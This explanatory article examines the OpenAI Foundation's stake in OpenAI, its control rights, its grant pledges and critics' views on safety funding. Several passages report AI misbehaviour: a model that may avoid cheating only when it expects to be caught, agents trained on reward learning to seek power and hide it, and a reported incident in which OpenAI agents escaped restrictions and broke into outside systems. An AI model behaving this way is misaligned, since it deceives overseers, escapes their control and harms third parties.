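# Will the OpenAI Foundation's equity stake fund AI safety work?

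## What the Foundation owns and what it has promised

The OpenAI Foundation is the American nonprofit that controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. It owns roughly a quarter of OpenAI's business, a stake worth well over $100 billion. In October 2025 it pledged $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", its name for helping society withstand the risks of more capable AI. Part of the resilience programme falls within AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. That field includes alignment, the technical problem of making AI systems do what their developers and users intend. How much of the Foundation's money will go to AI safety, and when, depends partly on how its promises are worded and partly on who controls the shares.

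### How a nonprofit came to control a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory with the stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors. The nonprofit managed the subsidiary, capped investors' earnings from it, and was entitled to any profit above the caps. The nonprofit then did much less ordinary charitable work itself. Beaty (2026) reports in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* that its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019. In 2024 it gave away $7.6 million.

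In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* reports that this episode set off the effort to restructure. OpenAI's first plan, from December 2024, would have left the nonprofit to run charitable projects in health care, education and science, with no more say over the business than any other minority shareholder.

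The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, both supervise charities and could have opposed OpenAI's restructuring. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who, according to OpenAI, are all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024. Under pressure from both states, OpenAI agreed the following spring to keep the nonprofit in control. Jennings then issued a "statement of no objection", and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) that his office would not oppose the plan in court. OpenAI completed the restructuring, which it calls a recapitalization, on 28 October 2025.

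### The stake

The recapitalization turned OpenAI's for-profit arm into OpenAI Group PBC ("the company"), a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public mission. It also removed the profit caps, and with them the nonprofit's claim on all profits above the caps. In exchange, the nonprofit, now renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company's shares. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, valued those shares at about $130 billion in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025). At that price, the whole company would be worth about $500 billion. Some critics think the nonprofit gave up far more than it received.

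The Foundation also received a warrant, which is a right to receive more shares if a stated condition is met. OpenAI's condition is that the share price "increases greater than tenfold after 15 years". Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by a group of nonprofit lawyers and a former OpenAI employee who campaigned on the issue, interprets this as a tenfold rise at any point during the 15 years. Read literally, the phrase means the price is tested only at the end of the 15 years, in 2040. Under either reading, the company's value would have to rise from $500 billion to more than $5 trillion, and further still if it issues new shares in the meantime, because the condition concerns the price of one share. When the deal closed, OpenAI said the additional equity would be "significant" but did not disclose how many shares the warrant would bring.

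Not For Private Gain also raised the concern that the warrant rewards the Foundation if the company grows very fast, while the Foundation is also the body meant to slow the company down when safety requires it.

The nonprofit had about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025, according to the New York Times, which obtained a tax filing and described it in December 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the filing lists $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares at the end of 2025. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) describes those rights as warrants and notes that the $167 billion total makes the Foundation the largest charity in the United States by assets, ahead of the Gates Foundation.

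The nonprofit gained less than $167 billion in a year, because its old claim on profits above the caps was also worth something, and the $14 million clearly left that claim out. The new figures are estimates, since OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange at the end of 2025 and the $26.8 billion is a guess at the present value of a right that may never pay anything.

OpenAI's valuation has since risen considerably, and the latest reported figure is $1.25 trillion, from November 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). If the Foundation still owned 26%, its shares would be worth about $325 billion. That is better treated as an upper limit, because funding rounds usually create new shares, which reduce the percentage held by anyone who does not buy. The November round alone would reduce a 26% stake only to about 25.8%, but there were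 earlier rounds after the recapitalization. Nearly all of this wealth is on paper, as the Chronicle of Philanthropy points out, and the Foundation must turn some of it into cash before making grants with it.

### Who controls whom

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of stock, the Class N shares, rather than through its 26% stake. These shares appear in the agreement OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025). As long as the Foundation holds them, its board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its main assets, issue more Class N shares or, with some exceptions, create other stock that votes on directors. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N shares, and it must notify California 21 days before consenting to any change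 that would materially weaken them.

Because control depends on the Class N shares and not on a percentage, it appears the Foundation could sell ordinary shares to pay for grants and remain in charge. But other shareholders can also dismiss company directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. While the Foundation holds 26%, a dismissal it votes against would need the support of about nine in ten of the remaining shares. That fraction would fall if the Foundation sold shares.

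The Foundation's powers are strongest on safety. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions Jennings obtained. The company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. The Safety and Security Committee, which reviews how OpenAI develops and releases its models, remains a committee of the Foundation's board. It can demand changes to a model or halt its release, even when the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, though he may attend all of the company's board meetings as an observer.

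The Californian agreement also requires the company to give the Foundation free access to its research, models and employees, to the extent the Foundation reasonably needs it for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. This access might be valuable to the Foundation as a grantmaker, because funders of AI safety research outside OpenAI have no such right to a leading developer's resources.

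Even some critics thought these terms fairly good. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attacked the price but was "reasonably happy" with the provisions on control, though he would have liked the Foundation to hire and fire the chief executive directly. Not For Private Gain judged the outcome much better than the December 2024 plan but clearly worse than the old arrangement, in which the nonprofit managed the business outright. On matters other than safety and security, the company's directors may weigh profit against the mission. Not For Private Gain gave lobbying as an example of a decision where the two could conflict.

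The overlap between the two boards weakens the Foundation's control over the company. When the deal closed, they had the same members except for Kolter, who sat only on the Foundation's board. The Foundation's power to appoint and dismiss company directors is a check only if someone on its board is prepared to dismiss them, and everyone but Kolter would be dismissing themselves. Both states required a second Foundation-only director within a year, by late October 2026. California's wording is "at least one current NFP director" ("NFP" is the nonprofit), so OpenAI could comply by taking an existing Foundation director off the company's board, without appointing anyone new. Directors who serve on both boards must also attend yearly training on their separate duties. Not For Private Gain argued that if these directors are loyal to the company first, the power to appoint and remove is "effectively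 meaningless". Mowshowitz thought that Altman had already captured the board.

However, the attorneys general can act if the Foundation's directors neglect their duties, and the agreement with California ends only if both sides consent in writing. The legal threat is real, but it is much harder to know how often either office would act on it against one of the most valuable companies in the country.

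### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its early years, accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a moneymaking business behind his back. He asked a court to undo the reorganization and remove both men, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, and to make OpenAI and Microsoft, a major shareholder, hand over up to $180 billion.

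On 18 May 2026, after a trial of about three weeks, a jury of nine took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Because he missed both deadlines, the court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. He announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, the Free Press Journal reported. The recapitalization stands unless an appeal succeeds. Fortune (2026) noted that the judge had already hinted he would struggle there, because the date on which his time ran out is a question of fact and she saw substantial evidence for the jury's answer.

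### The promises

Before the recapitalization, OpenAI's only planned giving was a $50 million fund for community nonprofits. In the announcement of 28 October 2025, Taylor wrote that the Foundation "will initially focus on a $25B commitment across two areas". One was health and curing diseases, starting with open scientific datasets and funding for scientists. The other was "technical solutions to AI resilience", which Taylor compared to the cybersecurity industry that grew up around the internet.

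The sum came to about a fifth of the Foundation's stake at the time. Taylor set no deadline for spending it, and he did not say how the Foundation would divide it between health and resilience, or how much of the resilience money would go to making AI systems themselves safer. The Foundation could keep the pledge as written by spending $24 billion on health and $1 billion on resilience, or the reverse.

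On 24 March 2026, Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* gave a nearer-term target. The Foundation "expects to invest at least $1 billion" over the next year in four programmes: life sciences and curing diseases, jobs and economic impact, AI resilience, and community programmes. The resilience programme's name no longer included the word "technical", and the programme now covered biosecurity, AI model safety, and the effects of AI on children. The Foundation uses "AI model safety" to mean making AI systems "safer by default" through independent testing, stronger industry standards, and basic research on avoiding safety problems or catching them early.

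The two promises overlap only in part. Money for jobs and community programmes counts towards the $1 billion but not the $25 billion, so the Foundation could meet its one-year target and still have made only a small start on the larger pledge. The March announcement again gave no amounts for the separate programmes. "Expects to invest" is also weaker than a commitment, though the Foundation does seem to be on course. 凤凰网 reported that by early December 2026 the Foundation had approved about $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million.

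Section 4942 of the US Internal Revenue Code requires a private foundation, typically one endowed by a single family or company, to distribute about 5% of its investment assets each year or pay a tax on the shortfall. The rule does not cover public charities, and OpenAI's nonprofit files its tax returns as a public charity despite being called a foundation. On assets of $167 billion, 5% would be more than $8 billion a year, while the Foundation's grants in 2025 came to about $41 million. Neither attorney general made a minimum level of giving a condition of the deal.

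## The Foundation's case for AI resilience, and where its money has gone

The law sets no minimum on the Foundation's giving, so it largely decides for itself what to fund. Its fullest defence of AI resilience is an essay that Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, published on 1 June 2026. Zaremba worked at OpenAI for more than a decade, first running its robotics work, before moving to the Foundation in March 2026 to lead the resilience programme.

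### The argument from fire and electricity

In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba places AI among the "general purpose technologies", economists' term for inventions that reshape a whole society, such as the printing press and the internet. Zaremba claims that no such technology has ever become safe on its own. Fire, for example, burned down cities until people developed fire-resistant materials, hydrants, professional fire departments and building codes.

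Electricity is the closer parallel, because companies were selling it while it was still dangerous. Thomas Edison's first power station began lighting Manhattan in 1882. Fires and electrocutions followed, and some cities debated whether to give up the technology. Insulated wires, circuit breakers, independent testing bodies such as Underwriters Laboratories, and a national wiring code helped make it safer, and public money brought power to places that private companies had not served. Most of these have a rough counterpart in what the Foundation says it will fund: independent tests of AI models, industry standards, and protection for organisations that cannot afford their own.

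Zaremba reckons that resilience to fire took millennia and resilience to electricity took decades, but that resilience to AI must be built in years. This short timeline is the best reason for a charity to get involved. If safety institutions normally develop slowly in response to disasters, someone has to fund them early when a technology moves too fast for that.

Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment. He still calls alignment critical, but now "only one part of the puzzle". There are good reasons for this view. Even a developer that aligns its own models perfectly can't control anyone else's. A model that does what its user wants is dangerous if the user wants to make a pathogen, and it can put people out of work because it works well. Zaremba made the point about jobs in an interview with the journalist Alex Heath, adding that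 "there is no way to align fire" (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*). Heath took the word "resilience" to imply that OpenAI sees AI's advance as inevitable and as something for society to withstand.

The analogy works well for harms that people cause with AI or that result from AI working as intended, but less well for AI systems that act against their developers' wishes. Fire has no goals, whereas Zaremba warns in his essay that models could "break out", deceive people or pursue aims their designers never gave them. Researchers can also try to align an AI system, which nobody could do with fire, so the remark to Heath goes further than the essay does.

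### What the four areas would pay for

The essay names four areas to start with: biological threats, cybersecurity, AI model safety, and AI's effects on young people. Zaremba says the Foundation chose them because the risks are large and near, and because early work could have an immediate effect.

The Foundation worries that AI will make it easier to design harmful pathogens. Nobody knows which pathogen an attacker would choose, so the Foundation favours "pathogen-agnostic" defences, which work against any of them. It would pay for ways to keep dangerous expertise, equipment and materials from people who would misuse them, early detection of new outbreaks, protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical countermeasures. Much of this would be just as useful in a natural pandemic, so the money would not be wasted if the threat from AI turned out to be smaller than feared.

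Cybersecurity was not among the areas Taylor listed in March. AI models can now find and exploit software flaws that once required specialist teams, and they can help defenders fix them. Large companies can pay for such help, so the Foundation plans to concentrate on important organisations that cannot. It also wants to prepare for new security problems that AGI would bring. In one job advertisement, *Program Director, Formal Methods*, the OpenAI Foundation seeks someone to build a portfolio of grants and contracts in formal methods, which are techniques for proving mathematically that a program behaves as its specification requires. The director would get significant work under way "in months, not years".

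For young people, the Foundation would begin with independent research on how AI affects learning, development and human relationships. It hopes the results will shape how companies design AI products, and help schools and families decide whether and how to use them.

Model safety is the area closest to what most people in the field mean by AI safety. Zaremba accepts that AI companies already spend heavily on it, but argues that the problem also needs capable people outside them. The essay proposes funding independent institutions that evaluate models, public infrastructure for verifying that deployed models are safe, and alignment science that benefits the whole field. According to another OpenAI Foundation job advertisement, *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, the grants could cover red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), interpretability (working out what happens inside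 a model) and control (preventing harm even from a model that is not aligned). As described, the programme could support most kinds of technical AI safety research. The officer would also identify organisations that ought to exist and find people to start them.

The economy is a fifth area, but an awkward one because it also has its own programme. A footnote to Zaremba's essay calls AI's economic effects part of the "broader AI resilience agenda", and the model safety advertisement lists the future of the economy as part of AI Resilience's work. Taylor's March announcement treated jobs as a separate programme outside the $25 billion pledge, but under this wider definition the Foundation could count spending on jobs as resilience spending towards the pledge.

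### The case for health research

The other half of the $25 billion pledge concerns disease. Jacob Trefethen, who previously oversaw more than $500 million in science and health grants at Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, leads this work. He began with Alzheimer's disease. Trefethen points out in *AI for Alzheimer's* that death rates at any given age have fallen in recent decades for heart disease, infectious disease and some cancers, but that medicine has made almost no progress against neurodegenerative disease. Researchers have tested more than 100 Alzheimer's drugs in clinical trials since 2000, and nearly all either failed to work or had unwanted side effects.

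Trefethen's explanation is that Alzheimer's has no single cause. Hundreds of genetic and environmental factors seem to interact over decades, in an organ that is hard to study and hard to get drugs into. He thinks AI suits the problem because it can reason across many kinds of data at once, and he regards the disease as a test of what AI can do for health. The grants would support five kinds of work:

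- mapping the causes of the disease by exposing lab-grown brain tissue to different combinations of risk factors, with the Arc Institute among the collaborators;
- designing drugs with AI and testing them in cells, tissues and animals;
- building open datasets on how drugs act and how the disease progresses;
- finding better biomarkers, such as blood tests, for diagnosis and clinical trials;
- testing cheap treatments that are already off patent, such as lithium orotate and an older shingles vaccine.

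Companies have little reason to pay for trials of the off-patent treatments, since they could not recover the cost.

A similar argument supports the second health programme. AI has recently made discoveries in mathematics, where researchers can check a result without collecting new data. But Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, expect many medical breakthroughs to require new data, and note that some valuable datasets are never created because no single institution has enough reason to fund them. One grantee, OpenADMET, will gather data on how small molecules move through the body, which is hard to predict and often the reason drugs fail in trials. It will also run open competitions to predict the results, like those that preceded AI's success at predicting protein structures. Another, CTD Commons, will try to acquire and publish the regulatory files of abandoned drugs.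 The University of North Carolina will collect tumour data for personalised cancer vaccines.

A third programme, on diseases that kill especially large numbers of people, was still hiring, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Program Officer, High-Burden Diseases*.

These are good reasons for charity to pay for open data and unprofitable trials. They also apply to independent testing of AI models, which has widespread benefits but few buyers willing to pay for it, so they do not show that health deserves more than safety.

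### What the Foundation has announced

The Foundation's first grants went to American community organisations rather than to health research or resilience. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports that it awarded $40.5 million to 208 of these organisations in December 2025. That was almost all of the roughly $41 million it gave that year. Recipients could spend the money as they liked, and the Associated Press (2025) observed that few were dedicated to technology. The remaining $9.5 million of the original fund went mostly to health organisations, including Every Cure, which uses AI to look for new uses for approved drugs.

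A second $50 million round followed on 1 October 2026. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 recipients, including legal aid offices, arts groups and local newsrooms. Nashville Jazz Workshop, for example, plans to make its concert archive searchable. Recipients can use any company's AI tools, or none.

The jobs programme is the largest single announcement so far. Heath reported $250 million, and *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, by Siddarth and Zaremba, confirms it as an "initial" commitment. The programme would improve how governments and researchers measure AI's economic effects, help workers through the disruption, and test ways of sharing the gains, such as public wealth funds. Siddarth and Zaremba expected to announce the first initiatives later in 2026, so in May the money was still a pledge. Some of the money may also pay for the Foundation's own work.

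| Programme | Date announced | Amount | Recipients | Stage when announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community fund, first grants | December 2025 | $40.5 million | 208 nonprofits | Approved, probably since paid |
| Community fund, remaining grants | Spring 2026 | $9.5 million | Five health organisations and a journalism institute | Approved |
| Alzheimer's research | April 2026 | More than $100 million | Six research institutions | Pledged, approval being finalised |
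| Jobs and economic impact | May 2026 | $250 million | None named | Pledged |
| AI resilience | June 2026 | More than $130 million | None named | Pledged, approval being finalised |
| Health data | September 2026 | More than $125 million | Nonprofits and universities | Approved, judging by the wording |
| Community fund, second round | October 2026 | $50 million | 163 nonprofits | Approved |

These announcements total about $705 million. Roughly 35% is for jobs, 32% for health research, 18% for resilience and 14% for the community fund. The resilience money covers four areas, including model safety. The percentages are only a rough guide to the Foundation's priorities, because they mix firm grants with pledges and the Foundation has since approved more than it has announced in detail.

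### The reported $1 billion

The Foundation reportedly approved $1 billion in grants in the eight months to early December 2026. News outlets disagree about the figure's source. 钛媒体's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* attributes it to the Foundation's tax filing, which cannot be right because the filing covers 2025 and the eight months began around April 2026.

东方财富网's *OpenAI基金会据悉持有价值1670亿美元股份 跻身全美最大慈善机构之列* (2026) gives the figure directly after a remark by a Foundation spokesperson but doesn't explicitly attribute it to them. 凤凰网 does much the same in a story that draws on the New York Times's account of the filing. Most likely, the Foundation gave the number to the Times and other outlets repeated it. If so, the figure comes from the organisation best placed to know. None of these reports breaks it down by programme or recipient.

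The public announcements do not account for all the money the Foundation has approved. Announcements since the beginning of April total about $415 million, excluding the jobs programme. If the Foundation had also approved the entire $250 million for jobs by December, the total would be about $665 million. That leaves between $335 million and $585 million in approved grants without a matching announcement, or a little less if the amounts announced as "more than" a given figure turned out higher. Some of this money may have gone to model safety, but this is not stated in any of the reports.

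### Who has received resilience money

Zaremba wrote in June that the Foundation would share its first resilience grants "soon". One recipient, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent catastrophic pandemics, has since disclosed a $17.2 million grant for its Detection division, which monitors for new pathogens. The money should let the division expand its monitoring and get results faster, so that outbreaks are noticed sooner. It is unclear whether the grant is part of the $130 million that Zaremba mentioned.

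The grant fits Zaremba's argument closely. SecureBio says the world needs defences that do not rely on any one company's safeguards, and early warning would help regardless of whose AI model an attacker had used. The grant also raises doubts about SecureBio's independence, because another of its divisions tests AI models, including OpenAI's, for biological risks. SecureBio says it made clear that the grant would not influence what it says about any company's models, and that the Foundation fully agreed. That is some reassurance, but any organisation that hopes for another grant has some reason to stay on good terms with its funder. The problem would be harder to avoid in the model safety programme, where the Foundation might be paying for tests of OpenAI's own models.

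The Foundation does not appear to have published a list of its resilience grants, and no recipient or total for model safety seems to be public. It named all 163 recipients of its new community grants in October, so it can publish such lists. It may have good reasons for delay, such as unsigned agreements or security work that a grantee would rather not advertise, but outsiders cannot tell whether any apply.

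The Foundation's hiring suggests that it was still at an early stage of building a full programme of model safety grants. It advertised for a "founding grantmaker" to fill the job of *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, and data.org's listing gave 30 September 2026 as the closing date. The new officer would recommend grants to the Foundation's board and report "for the moment" to Lennart Heim, the director of AI Resources. The Foundation may still have funded some model safety work by then, since Zaremba's team was finalising $130 million in grants within months of starting and could have approved safety grants without a specialist.

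The OpenAI Foundation's *Program Officer, AI Resources* describes plans for Heim's team to supply AI itself to grantees in every resilience area, and to study how much of it they can put to good use. This could help safety researchers a lot, because their experiments often need large amounts of computing power. The OpenAI Foundation's *Open roles* page says one person might specialise in managing the relationship with OpenAI's business and securing "tokens and model access" from it. Tokens are the units of text by which AI companies usually charge for their models. If the Foundation buys them at commercial prices, part of its grant budget will return to the company as revenue. If the company donates them or discounts them heavily, the support would cost the Foundation much less than its market value.

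### The company's own pledges

The company also funds work on AI's risks, and its pledges are easily mistaken for the Foundation's. On 3 September 2026 it committed $1 billion to cyberdefence (The Straits Times, *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, 2026). The programme provides training, technical support and subsidised access to OpenAI's security tools. It will start with American water utilities, electricity grid operators, local governments, community banks and nonprofits, many of which are the kind of organisation the Foundation's cybersecurity programme is meant to protect.

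That $1 billion is separate from the Foundation's target of investing at least $1 billion over a year, and from the $1 billion in approved grants that newspapers reported in December. It is largely a discount on the company's own products, so it may cost the company much less than $1 billion, and could win customers who later pay full price. Cash grants from the Foundation would let the same organisations choose another supplier or spend the money on staff.

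The company also makes some cash grants. In August 2026 it funded research on AI's economic and social effects at organisations including the American Enterprise Institute and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, according to *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026). OpenAI also announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, a British government fund for alignment research, and said that progress would benefit from independent researchers pursuing approaches different from its own. This is the clearest public example of OpenAI money going to outside alignment research, but it came from the company and is less than half of what the Foundation gave SecureBio to detect pathogens.

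## Zvi Mowshowitz's case that the priorities miss the main danger

Zvi Mowshowitz writes a widely read newsletter about AI and thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could kill everyone. He published his post on the recapitalization on 31 October 2025, before the Foundation had awarded its first community grants, so much of it is prediction. He does not appear to have published a later assessment of the $1 billion target or Zaremba's programme, though he has written again about how well the Foundation oversees the company.

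### Health research and the mission

Mowshowitz called curing diseases "a generally worthy cause that is highly off mission", because he understands OpenAI's mission as making sure the arrival of AGI goes well. He expected the Foundation to start by paying to develop and spread AI in medicine, which would do some good and earn OpenAI good publicity without making advanced AI any less dangerous.

The Foundation interprets the same mission differently. Taylor listed faster medical breakthroughs among the benefits AI could bring. If AI helped find a treatment for Alzheimer's, it would plainly be benefiting humanity, so calling such work "off mission" is too strong.

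The complaint is more convincing as a criticism of priorities. A new drug usually takes a decade or more to reach patients, so most health grants will help patients only if people still control AI by then. Governments and drug companies also spend far more on medicine than anyone spends on AI safety, so an extra billion dollars would probably make more difference to safety research than to medicine. That comparison is weaker for trials of off-patent drugs, which have few other funders.

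### The breadth of "resilience"

Taylor's pledge was for "technical solutions to AI resilience". Altman, summarising a public question-and-answer session that week, described resilience as everything that could help society through the transition to a world with AGI. He included technical safety, "but also things like economic impact, cyber security, and much more".

Mowshowitz called the resilience category "infinitely broad". The Foundation could spend the money on some of the most important technical research in the world, on ordinary charity, or on any mix of the two, and still accurately call it resilience.

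Zaremba's essay answered part of Mowshowitz's criticism by naming four areas and explaining the choice. But the Foundation has not published a budget for each area, so model safety could still receive very little. The economic work that Altman mentioned has so far received a larger public commitment than all four areas combined.

The ten headlines on *Nyheder*, the OpenAI Foundation's Danish-language news page, give a similar impression. In autumn 2026 they covered topics such as AI forecasts for smallholder farmers, help for city governments and the new community grants, but none announced money for model safety. This is weak evidence, since the Foundation has approved grants it has not announced. But a year after Mowshowitz's post, outsiders still could not tell how much of the resilience money would go to technical safety.

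### Mundane safety and superintelligence

Mowshowitz's main objection would apply even if the Foundation spent the resilience money well. He expected most of it to go to "mundane safety", his term for protection against the near-term harms of AI, as opposed to loss of control over far more capable systems. He thought this work was worth doing but unlikely to decide how things turn out, and wrote that making society resilient and hoping for the best amounts to having "no plan". He assumed that resilience would get about $12 billion, half of the pledge, and argued that this was far too much.

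In *AI 185 preference cascade*, a weekly roundup from September 2026, Mowshowitz judged OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to be substantially better aligned in everyday use than Sol, an earlier model. This did not reassure him much, because he also thought Astra would avoid cheating when it expected to be caught. A model like that could look safer in tests while being no safer when nobody can check its work.

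Zaremba would reply that even perfect alignment at one company leaves society exposed to everyone else's AI. Another reply is that the same defences might limit a misaligned AI. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" asked what risk of losing control would remain if models could neither improve themselves nor create biological threats, since people could unplug the data centre. Mowshowitz wrote that it scares him when people at AI companies say such things, and left readers to work out how an AI could still take over.

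Roon has a point about biology, because the Foundation's pathogen-agnostic defences would still work if an AI had made the pathogen. But they do nothing against an AI that gains power by hacking, making money or persuading people to help it, and an AI much cleverer than its opponents would look for a route they had left open. The value of resilience therefore depends on how far and how quickly AI surpasses people. It could help a great deal against systems only somewhat more capable than their human opponents, but much less against the far more capable systems that Mowshowitz fears most.

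OpenAI's safety incidents in 2026 gave some evidence for both sides. AI agents escaped their restrictions and broke into outside computer systems without OpenAI's researchers knowing, according to a TechCrunch report that InternetUA (2026) published in Ukrainian. Stronger cybersecurity at the targets, of the kind the Foundation plans to fund, would have made the break-ins harder. But the agents' behaviour and OpenAI's failure to notice it were problems inside the company.

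Mowshowitz does not object to mundane safety work, and he called the company's promise of $1 billion in credits for cyberdefence "Excellent." He worries that such work will replace research on controlling superintelligence. His prediction may turn out wrong, because the model safety programme could support that research. Its job advertisement mentions interpretability and control. Even then, people would disagree about what to fund. Mowshowitz takes seriously an argument that control research does harm by containing bad behaviour that developers ought to study and cure, though he thinks the argument is weaker once such behaviour could be deadly.

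### Money returning to OpenAI

Mowshowitz also expected much of the money to return to OpenAI, a prediction he credits to the journalist Garrison Lovely. The Foundation would buy OpenAI's services for other nonprofits, and this spending would also serve to market the company and satisfy critics. Mowshowitz thought the original $50 million community fund "looked a lot like exactly this".

The fund turned out differently. Its first recipients included churches, food banks and after-school programmes, as Sara Herschander reported in Vox's *OpenAI accidentally built one of the world's richest charities. Now what?* (2026). Recipients in the first and second rounds did not have to use OpenAI's products. Some will no doubt choose ChatGPT, but the grants are not a disguised way of buying OpenAI's products.

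The part about satisfying critics has held up somewhat better. Several of the first recipients belonged to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of Californian nonprofits that had opposed OpenAI's move away from nonprofit status. The Foundation may have meant the grants to win them over, or it may simply have judged the applications fairly, which would count in its favour.

However, community grants are a small part of the planned spending, and the Foundation's plan to supply AI to its resilience grantees will be a better test. The Californian agreement gives the Foundation a right to free access, so it has good grounds for refusing to pay commercial prices, at least for its own use. It is less clear whether the Foundation could pass unlimited free access on to hundreds of grantees.

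Even if the access were free, the company could gain users who later pay. Safety researchers might also come to depend on the company whose models they are supposed to scrutinise.

### The "theft" charge

The post's title calls the recapitalization potentially the largest theft in human history. The charge is that the nonprofit lost its claim to profits above the old caps. Brockman had written that if OpenAI succeeded, "all but a fraction" of the value it created would go back to the world.

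Mowshowitz cites the finance columnist Matt Levine's estimate that the caps added up to about $272 billion. By that estimate, if the company eventually produced $1 trillion for its owners, the nonprofit would have received $728 billion under the caps but would get $260 billion from its 26% share. If the company produced only $300 billion, the nonprofit would have received $28 billion under the caps and would now get $78 billion. The nonprofit gets the same amount under both arrangements if the company produces about $368 billion, so it gave up most of its gains from great success in exchange for more money if OpenAI does only moderately well. These figures are rough, because Mowshowitz thought Levine's estimate was low even when it was new, and later investors would have raised the total.

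Mowshowitz put the loss at more than $250 billion, said one could plausibly argue for over $500 billion, and left the full calculation to others. He also corrected his post, having wrongly believed that OpenAI's $500 billion valuation excluded the nonprofit's claim on profits. Since the valuation included that claim, a loss of $250 billion would mean that the old claim was worth at least $380 billion, or about three quarters of the company. That is possible if most of OpenAI's value lies in a small chance of enormous profits, but it is a high estimate. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, gave a more cautious range of "tens or hundreds of billions".

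The usual defence is that OpenAI could not have kept raising money with the caps in place. A commenter on the post argued that people who invested after Altman's brief dismissal did so on the understanding that OpenAI would become a fairly normal company. The commenter thought that without that change, the nonprofit's larger claim would have been worth less than 26% of the company is now.

Mowshowitz accepts that new investors might insist on uncapped shares, but sees no reason to remove the caps for Microsoft and other existing investors. He also doubts that people who bought in when OpenAI was worth less than $200 billion would have demanded refunds when it was worth $500 billion. He allows that OpenAI may have needed the deal to overcome other obstacles. He has the better argument on the narrow question of fundraising, though "theft" is his moral judgement and no court has made such a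 finding.

Mowshowitz wrote that $25 billion "can move needles" if the Foundation spends it soon, but that it would matter much less as an endowment paid out over many years. David Manheim has since argued for faster spending in *$1 billion is not enough* (2026).

Mowshowitz found the Foundation's control rights better than he expected. He thinks they matter more than its share of the profits, if they last and the Foundation uses them wisely.

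### Paul Christiano and oversight of the company

The OpenAI Foundation can reduce the risks of AI by funding work outside OpenAI and by changing what OpenAI does. In September 2026 it strengthened its influence over the company by appointing Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee, and by making him a non-voting observer on the company's board. The announcement includes no mention of a grantmaking role for him.

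Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models on people's judgements of their answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later advised the US government on testing advanced models. He still holds that government post, but in that role he will take no part in model evaluations or anything to do with OpenAI.

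Christiano gave his reasons in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). AI systems may soon be able to do AI research without people, and each improvement would then produce more and better artificial researchers. He thinks this could lead to superintelligence within months. Developers also train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could teach the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. He estimated the risk of catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years.

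Christiano does not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry is on track to make this risk acceptable. He wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He wants developers to improve their safeguards, slow down where necessary, share evidence about risks and work towards common standards. A grantmaker cannot do most of this for them. But he also wants the world to judge developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify, and the Foundation could help by funding independent testing.

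By November Christiano's estimate had risen. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano now considered the risk of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10% than to 1%. Christiano also said that companies should stop improving their training algorithms for now because the methods are too easy to steal. He was speaking as a private citizen, and his views do not show what the committee will do.

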